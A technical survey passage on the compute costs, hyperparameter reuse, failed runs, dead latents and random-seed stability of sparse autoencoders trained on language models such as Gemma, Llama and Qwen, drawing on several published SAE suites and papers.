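Gemma Scope, the 2024 release from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account. Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs at three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and also covered a few layers of the 27B model and the 9B chat model. They describe the main release as more than 400 SAEs, counting all the sparsity levels at one layer, site and width as one SAE. Counted separately, there are over 2,000, or about five sparsity levels for each combination of layer, site and width. They don't give the exact number of levels at each site.

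Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about 1 million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The project used more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. They don't say whether this total includes their preliminary sweeps, such as the bandwidth sweeps.

A rough calculation shows how much room the total leaves for unreleased runs. An SAE with $M$ latents and activations of $d$ entries has about $2dM$ weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Over $T$ tokens, that makes

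$$C_{SAE} \approx 12\,d\,M\,T.$$

Adding this up over roughly 430 combinations of model, layer, site and width gives about $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations for one sparsity level, or $6\times10^{22}$ for five. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations, so the released SAEs alone took roughly 19% as much compute, which is close to the stated total.

The preliminary sweeps were therefore either small compared with the release or not part of the total. The estimate is too imprecise to show which, because the average number of levels is uncertain. Changing that average by half a level changes the result by about two percentage points, enough compute for nearly 140 full-length runs with 131,072 latents on the 9B model.

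### Storing and sharing activations

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations from a single site and layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. A single SAE on that model needed more than 1 gibibyte per second to avoid waiting for data, so disk speed was a bottleneck. To reduce disk reads, several training runs, for example with different values of λ, could share servers. Each server read its part of the data once and passed the batches to every run that needed them. If a run crashed or fell behind, the server could go through the data again to supply what the run had missed.

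Sharing activations between runs probably cut the compute by more than half. One pass through a language model produces activations for all its layers and sites, so generating them once per model took roughly $10^{21}$ operations. Generating them separately for each of the 2,000 runs would have taken about $8\times10^{22}$, more than training the SAEs took, even if each pass stopped at the layer it needed.

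However, some of the storage was used for tuning, and a count of operations does not include it. Lieberum and colleagues note that generating activations during training would be preferable if the exact hyperparameters were known in advance. They stored the activations partly so that they could sweep sparsity separately from other settings and "retrain SAEs at will".

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice in *Llama Scope*. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and generated the activations during training, which let them train an SAE on a single A100 graphics card without a large disk array. But the language model must regenerate the same activations for each SAE width at a given position, so a group without fast storage needs more compute for every additional configuration it tries.

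### What four releases disclose

Llama Scope consists of 256 TopK SAEs, with two widths at four positions in each of 32 layers. One of the four positions uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

DeepMind's second suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, with 188 layers in total. Its configurations include two widths and two target L0 values at three sites in every layer, plus transcoders with and without an extra linear connection. If DeepMind released every combination, that makes 2,256 SAEs and 1,504 transcoders. Each also has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model, which brings the total to about 7,500, not counting the additional widths at selected layers.

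*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes JumpReLU SAEs trained on three Qwen3 chat models. The configurations add up to about 450 SAEs, most of them for the smallest model. The team promised to release the weights "in the coming months".

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
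| Settings swept | λ; bandwidth, in preliminary runs | Not stated | Target L0 | Target L0, on the smallest model only |
| Settings inherited or held fixed | Same bandwidth and learning rate throughout | TopK recipe, with changes; k = 50 and same learning rate throughout | Bandwidth, learning rate and batch size from Gemma Scope | Bandwidth from Gemma Scope; same hyperparameters throughout |
| Tokens per run | 4–16 billion | Not stated | Not stated | 5–9 billion |
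| Runs released | Over 2,000 | 256 | Total not stated; about 7,500 or more | About 450 trained; weights promised |
| Runs not released | Bandwidth sweeps; number not stated | L1 baselines and ablations; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compute disclosed | Over 20% of GPT-3's; not stated whether this includes sweeps | Not stated | Not stated | 14 graphics cards; hours not stated |

None of the four reports the number of unreleased runs. Only Gemma Scope reports total compute, so an outside team can't estimate how much compute went into finding the settings for the other three.

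*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives a more detailed account, with separate compute figures for training, sweeps and evaluation. Most single-layer transcoder runs took about 3 hours on an H200 graphics card, but all the runs and sweeps on one layer of Gemma 3 4B together took about 300 hours, the equivalent of 100 such runs. Sweeps for a JumpReLU version took another 225 to 350 hours. Training five transcoders on all of the model's layers took only about 140 hours.

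The 300 hours include runs whose results appear in the paper, so they weren't all spent on tuning. The figures still show how misleading the time for a single run can be. The listed evaluations took roughly another 230 H200-hours, not counting thousands of processor hours for training probes.

### Why much of this compute is not waste

The sparsity levels in a released sweep count as results, and researchers may well want different ones for different tasks. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a guide to the SAEs for one of the Gemma 3 chat models, describes three ranges of L0 (10–20, 30–60 and 60–150). It recommends the middle range for most tasks and suggests looking at examples from each. Gemma Scope 2 also includes some repeats with different random seeds, so those runs are useful to others too.

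The usefulness of the extra sparsity levels depends on whether people use them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used Gemma Scope's "canonical" SAEs, a default selection with an L0 close to 100. If most users did the same, the other levels would mainly have helped to find a good default. Researchers could still use them to check whether a result depended on sparsity, which isn't possible with a single SAE.

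Small sweeps are also cheap. One SAEBench author, whose project is a collection of tests for SAEs, estimated that training six SAEs at six sparsity levels would cost about $1, including generating the activations. Each SAE would have 16,000 latents and train on Gemma 2 2B activations from 200 million tokens. By the formula above, plus a pass through about half of the language model, the whole sweep takes around $10^{18}$ operations.

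At the same price per operation, Gemma Scope's stated total compute would cost about $60,000, excluding storage and salaries. A hundred of the $1 sweeps would add less than 0.2%, so a team that tunes only at that scale omits little compute if it leaves its sweeps out of the total.

However, a run of 200 million tokens may be too short to show whether λ is right for DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, and the best learning rate also depends on the length of training. The $1 sweep is a good way to test whether a new method works at all, but a full-length run with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B would cost about $45 at the same rate, so trying 20 configurations would cost about $900 for each layer and site.

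Reusing settings avoids most tuning runs. McDougall and colleagues kept the bandwidth, learning rate and batch size from the first Gemma Scope for the second. If, hypothetically, DeepMind had needed 100 full-length runs to find those values, those runs would have added 5% to the runs in the first release, but only about 1% to the runs in both releases combined. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o. The dictionary has a k of 64 and auxiliary settings that match the company's 2024 recipe.

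Teams can also reuse trained weights. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the SAEs for the corresponding base models and fine-tuned them on conversations. They report that this sped up convergence and made L0 more stable. They also initialized SAEs spanning several layers from single-layer ones, which avoided the long training that such large networks need from a random start.

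### When inherited settings may not fit

These savings depend on the old settings suiting the new model. Even DeepMind, with the same code and closely related models, changed part of its recipe. Gemma Scope 2 raises λ over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000, uses a target L0, and adds a penalty on latents that fire too often. It also replaces an earlier method for initializing multi-layer SAEs, which joined single-layer SAEs and produced many redundant latents. McDougall and colleagues don't report how many runs these changes took to develop.

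The Qwen3 suite, by He, Wang and colleagues, is a less certain case. They used the Gemma Scope bandwidth with a learning rate about three times as high and batches five times as large. That bandwidth suits normalized activations, but their description of training doesn't mention normalization. If the activations weren't normalized, it could be far too narrow at some sites and suitable at others.

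Their results vary between sites. With 65,000 latents, the SAEs explained relatively little of the variance at both sparsity levels for the attention output of layer 2 in the smallest model and for the MLP outputs in the middle layers of the 4B model. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that these activations are harder to split into separate features.

That may be true, but unsuitable hyperparameters could produce the same pattern. Every SAE in the suite used the same settings, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Retraining the layer 2 SAE with each combination of three bandwidths and two learning rates would have been a worthwhile check. The six runs would use 5 billion tokens each, or 30 billion altogether, which is a little over 1% of the roughly 2.5 trillion tokens that the suite's SAEs processed in total.

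Two other suites, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, each used one learning rate for SAEs of different widths. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the learning rate should fall with the square root of the number of latents. The rule implies halving the rate between Llama Scope's SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, and an eightfold difference across Gemma Scope's widths, which differ by a factor of 64. The rule came from TopK SAEs trained to convergence, so it may not apply to JumpReLU or to shorter runs. Neither suite reports how much a separate rate for each width would have helped.

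When a team copies k from another model, a bad fit can be even harder to notice. A copied λ that doesn't suit the new model makes L0 too high or too low, so the team can see that something is wrong, but L0 still matches the target when k is unsuitable. Reconstruction error may also look normal for that sparsity level, even if a low k has made the latents mix features.

Teams working on almost the same model have chosen different values of k. He, Shu and colleagues used a k of 50 for every SAE and transcoder on Llama 3.1 8B, at both widths. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used a k of 128 for transcoders on the chat version of that model, while following earlier papers for other training techniques. Both values may be reasonable, since the first project was building a general resource and the second needed transcoders accurate enough to trace the model's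 reasoning. But the difference shows there is no standard value a new team can safely copy. Trying five more values of k at one layer of Llama Scope would have added only 2% to the number of runs.

Reuse also requires that the original team publish the settings. Qwen Scope, another suite for Qwen models, excludes activations with unusually large norms but doesn't specify the cutoff. To evaluate six of its SAEs, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Testing three cutoffs on finished SAEs takes little compute, but a team that wanted to train comparable SAEs would need more, because it would have to train a new SAE for each cutoff it tried.

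### What it takes to verify a saving

A more efficient training recipe is safe to reuse only if someone has tested its quality, and a careful test can take many more runs than the recipe itself. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, an undated post from the interpretability company Goodfire, chanind-goodfire studied whether storing numbers with fewer bits harms an SAE. The largest savings came from combining 16-bit weights with 8-bit optimizer state, the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. For an SAE with 262,144 latents, this reduced memory use from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.41 times as fast.

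The main quality comparison used 72 SAEs with 32,768 latents, each trained on 500 million tokens, for a total of 36 billion. The post describes eleven levels of precision, two language models and three random seeds, which makes only 66 SAEs. It also marks five of the results for one model as coming from a single run, so the exact number of repeats for each recipe is unclear.

Repeated runs were necessary because the differences were small. On a benchmark of 113 probing tasks, 8-bit optimizer state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Full-precision SAEs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056. A comparison with one run per recipe could easily have shown the 8-bit version ahead or behind by chance.

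Even with 72 SAEs, the probing tasks missed a problem with 8-bit optimizer state because it affected rare tokens. A separate test found it using tokens at the start of a sequence, which have unusually large activations and which training had excluded. On these tokens, the SAEs with 8-bit optimizer state had about 23 times the reconstruction error of full-precision SAEs. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average, reduced this to about twice the error and made each step only 1.6% slower.

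The post also shows how easily an inherited λ can stop working. With JumpReLU and the same λ, data and language model, L0 was about 17 at full precision, 70 with 8-bit optimizer state and 86 when random rounding was added. L0 probably rose because low precision rounded away small updates to the thresholds. Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds at full precision largely fixed this in a shorter test with one seed. BatchTopK would have avoided this drift in L0.

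The comparison can save more compute than it used if enough people use the result. At 262,144 latents, the faster recipe saves about 29% of the time per run. The test SAEs were an eighth as wide, so if training time is proportional to width, all 72 took about as long as nine full-precision runs at the larger size. The savings would make up that time after about 31 runs. If width made no difference to training time, it would take about 250. A project the size of Gemma Scope would make up the time either way, but a team training a handful of SAEs would save compute only by relying on Goodfire's tests instead of repeating them.

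## Unstable, failed and repeated runs

A run uses compute whether or not it produces a usable SAE. Teams publish little about runs that went wrong, mostly in appendices and figure captions. Some problems are visible only when a run is repeated. An SAE can have the right L0 and a low error, yet contain many latents that would not appear in a second run with a different random seed.

### Divergence and invalid numbers

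Gao and colleagues found that training on GPT-4's activations could diverge at higher learning rates. A run diverges when its updates overshoot so far that the error grows, which makes the next gradient even larger. They prevented this with gradient clipping, which made a substantial difference to SAEs trained for a fixed compute budget, but not to those trained to convergence. This is plausible because fixed-budget runs work best at higher learning rates, which are probably closer to the point where training diverges.

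A learning-rate sweep can also produce failures by design. To find the highest rate at which training converges, a team normally has to try at least one rate that is too high. Every run in Gao and colleagues' plot of their sweep has a number of tokens to convergence, so the plot probably leaves out any runs that diverged.

At large scale, Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead latents very occasionally became NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as dividing zero by zero. A single NaN can destroy a run because it spreads through the gradient into the weights, and every later output is then NaN too. They set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever it became NaN, "to prevent training run collapse". They don't explain the cause, but it may have been a division by zero, since they normalize this loss separately for each token.

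Even a very rare error can ruin a long run. The team trained the SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or about 305,000 steps at their usual batch size. If one step in a million produced a NaN, an unprotected run of that length would have a 26% chance of collapsing. A test run of 5,000 steps would have only a 0.5% chance, so the team would almost never see the problem in small tests.

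OpenAI didn't have enough compute to train the same SAE to convergence. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$, where $M$ is the number of latents. An SAE with 16 times as many latents therefore needs about six times as many tokens. Compute per token also rises 16-fold, so the total compute is nearly 100 times as large. The team had to leave its largest SAE out of the series it used to study converged SAEs. The SAE was still usable, so the run wasn't a failure. Because the learning rate was constant, the team could in principle have continued training from the saved weights.

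### Dead latents as lost compute

Dead latents are a partial failure, because the run finishes and the SAE works but has fewer useful latents than its size suggests. Templeton and colleagues report the share of dead latents for all three of their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and that share rises steeply with width. The last column below gives the total number of latents divided by the number still alive.

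| SAE | Latents | Dead | Compute per live latent, relative to no dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 4.2 million | 35% | 1.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, L1 | 33.6 million | 65% (about 12 million live) | 2.8 |
| GPT-4, TopK with countermeasures | 16 million | 7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 small, TopK without countermeasures | 2 million | Up to 90% | Up to 10 |

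The largest Anthropic SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.4 times as many live ones, or about 12 million. Anthropic could not have obtained the same result by training an SAE with 12 million latents if the dead share rises steadily with the logarithm of the width, because about half of those latents would have died, leaving only 6 million. The team needed the extra latents to end up with 12 million live ones using this recipe, so the compute was wasted only in comparison with a better recipe. Templeton and colleagues expected that improvements to training could reduce the number of dead latents.

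Dead latents can also be spare capacity during training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with countermeasures, the number of dead latents generally jumped early in the run and then fell, as latents that were useless at first came to represent something the others had missed. They also report anecdotally that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced the number of dead latents.

Some latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. A latent that fires once every 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample that Templeton and colleagues used, and one that fires once every 30 million has a 72% chance. Wide SAEs tend to have more latents for rare concepts, so the test may overstate the share of their latents that are dead. This seems unlikely to account for most of the 65%, but testing on 100 million tokens would show whether it does, without another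 training run.

### The Gated SAEs missing from a figure

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the share of dead latents in JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They trained gated SAEs with two loss functions. The original loss relies on restarting dead latents during training. The modified loss uses Anthropic's April 2024 version of the L1 penalty and doesn't need restarts.

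The panel for layer 20 has no results for the original loss. According to the caption, around 40% of the latents were dead at that layer, and this method is "therefore missing from the middle plot". Presumably, 40% would have been far off a scale suited to the other methods, which had few dead latents.

The omission does little harm. The caption gives the approximate share of dead features, and plotting it would only have made the gated baseline look worse next to JumpReLU. The paper also compares reconstruction quality for both losses, and the original performed about as well as the modified one. Readers mainly miss seeing how the share of dead features varied with sparsity.

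The result is mainly useful as a warning about reusing settings. With 131,072 latents per SAE, a 40% dead share means about 52,000 latents were useless after training on 8 billion tokens. The method's results do appear for layers 9 and 31, so a team that tested only those layers might have adopted the recipe for a whole suite and discovered the problem only after the full set of runs. The modified loss solved the problem by changing the penalty, which was probably a better use of compute than a long search for a better restart schedule.

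### What failures add to the cost of a successful run

Suppose a share $p$ of runs fails at random, and the team notices each failure after a fraction $f$ of the planned training and starts again. There are on average $p/(1-p)$ failures for every success, and each one uses $f$ of a full run. The expected compute for one successful run is therefore

$$1 + \frac{f\,p}{1-p}.$$

| Share of runs that fail | Noticed after 10% | Noticed after 50% | Noticed at the end |
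|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

If 20% of runs fail, the failures add 2.5% to the compute when the team catches them a tenth of the way through, and 25% when it catches them only at the end. These figures are hypothetical because none of the SAE papers cited so far reports the share of its runs that failed. People outside the laboratories therefore cannot tell whether failures add a little or a lot to the compute.

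The time it takes to notice a failure depends on its cause. An automatic check can catch a NaN immediately, and a team that saves its weights regularly can resume from the last good copy, which wastes even less compute than the formula suggests. Other problems, such as an L0 that barely moves early in a JumpReLU run, take much longer to spot. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, began to develop latents for known properties of text only after about 10 billion of its 40 billion tokens, so a team that judged the run by those properties alone would have had to wait for about a quarter of it.

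The formula also applies only if a repeated run might succeed. If an unsuitable setting caused the failure, every repeat will fail in the same way, and the team needs a new sweep instead. Even when failures are random, the average can hide the risk to a project that has the budget for only one large run. If the failure rate is 20% and failures are noticed at the end, such a project has an 80% chance of needing no extra compute and a 20% chance of ending up with no SAE.

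Failed runs and dead latents multiply each other's cost. If a share $d$ of the latents in a successful SAE is dead, the compute per live latent is

$$\frac{1}{1-d}\left(1+\frac{f\,p}{1-p}\right)$$

times the nominal figure. With 65% dead latents and a 20% failure rate noticed at the end, this comes to about 3.6. With 7% dead latents and failures noticed after a tenth of the run, it is only 1.1.

### How far two seeds agree

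A random seed determines an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed affects the result. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

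The latents of two SAEs have no common order, so the researchers paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

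Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as they added seeds. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If the matches are consistent across all nine, the SAEs together contain between 3.8 and 6.1 times as many distinct latents as any one of them. Many of the unmatched latents had clear explanations, though on average they were harder to interpret than the matched ones. Researchers can therefore use repeated runs to find new and useful latents as well as to check old ones.

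The agreement figures depend on the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best similarity, the share of latents whose best similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that meets the stricter criterion Paulo and Belrose used. It also filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions hardly align. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable unless their definitions match.

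Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 1 billion training tokens. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a similar decoder direction. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With k = 64, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between.

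The unstable latents contributed less to the SAE's reconstructions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them increased reconstruction error much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in frequency. An SAE's reconstruction error can therefore be reliable even though many of its latents depend on the seed.

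Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different directions within the same small region of activation space. They illustrate this with synthetic data containing 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty point in general directions, while the other 20 lie in one two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different seeds found nearly all of the 80, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was more consistent across seeds than the directions within it. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, although it may not explain all of them in a real model.

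### Whether TopK is less stable than L1

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the difference on GPT-2 and also tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents.

| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
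|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At an L0 of just over 60, L1 is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately. The lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the greater stability, because L1 at an L0 of 91 still has many more stable latents than TopK at an L0 of 32, although the two explain almost the same share of the variance. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both explain 90.2% of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues think the hard limit on active latents is the main cause of TopK's lower stability, which fits the nearly identical results for TopK and BatchTopK.

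TopK fixes the number of active latents, so a team that uses it can skip the search for λ. But if the team wants to make claims about particular latents, it has more reason to train repeats than a team that tunes λ. Two extra seeds take as many runs as the two pilots that might have been enough to find λ.

Longer training only partly reduces instability. In the main TopK setup, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, compared with about 10% after 1 billion. Using ten times the compute on one run would remove only about a fifth of the unstable latents, while the same compute could train ten seeds for 1 billion tokens each.

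Seed agreement is also a poor guide to choosing k. It falls as k rises in both studies, so a team that maximized it would tend to choose a low k. Different seeds could well learn the same incorrect, mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0.

Very low agreement between seeds can still reveal a failed configuration. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three values of k, using 8,192 latents and 1 billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. At k = 64, 64% of latents were stable, compared with 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256.

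At k = 256, only 21% of the latents fired at least 100 times over 1.3 million test tokens. If those 1,750 or so latents accounted for nearly all the activity, each fired on about 15% of tokens on average, which is hardly sparse. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so k was half the number of dimensions. Although these runs hit their target L0 exactly, they look more like failures than like normal SAEs with unusually strong seed effects. Rerunning them with a new seed would probably have produced the same problem.

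### How many seeds a comparison needs

The answer depends on whether a team is comparing average scores or making claims about individual latents. For average scores, a standard approximation for the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Goodfire's tests of low-precision training, probing scores varied by 0.0056 between seeds. If that is a standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 5 runs per method, and detecting the reported difference of 0.0027 takes about 69. For a difference of 0.02 the formula gives fewer than two, but three would be a sensible minimum because the team also has to estimate $\sigma$.

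An unreliable latent can pass the test by luck. If a latent has probability $r$ of reappearing in each other run, it appears in all $n-1$ of them with probability $r^{\,n-1}$.

| SAEs trained | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.75 | $r$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 8% | 63% |

If a latent must have a match in every run, a quarter of the latents that reappear only half the time still pass with three seeds, and 6% pass with five. Five is therefore a reasonable number for a paper that relies on particular latents. With ten or more, that requirement becomes too strict, and the share of runs with a match is a better measure. A team doesn't need to repeat every configuration in a sweep, because a single run is usually enough to rule out the clearly bad ones.

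Repeated runs are informative only if they vary the seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in personal communication that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope used the same seed, so nobody can tell from the suite how much a different seed would have changed its SAEs. Paulo and Belrose kept the order of the data fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so both sets of figures may overstate the agreement between fully independent runs.

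Short repeats are a poor substitute for full ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the full version from 25 million tokens onwards. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match, only 17% of BatchTopK latents matched the full version at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For L1, the figures were 41% and 47%.

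Those figures may overstate how well latents would match across runs with different seeds. In two of the three pairs of matching latents that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With so many latents, this would be very unlikely by chance, so the short and long runs probably started from the same weights. A short pilot can show whether an SAE will reconstruct well, but it is a much weaker guide to which latents a full run will find.

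Pooling the results of repeated runs can put some of their compute to use. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE of the original size. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had more stable latents. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs.

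Lim and colleagues tried to avoid most repeat runs by predicting which latents were stable from a single run. Their classifier uses six statistics, such as how often a latent fires and how similar its decoder direction is to its ten nearest neighbors. At k = 64, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to be stable, the opposite of what they had expected.

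A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on that model's own results, so a team could train several seeds on a small model and only one on a larger model from the same family. On GPT-2, the classifier ranked pairs correctly 77% of the time when the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit the new model, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when they didn't. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out every latent that matched in one of the other two SAEs but not in both.
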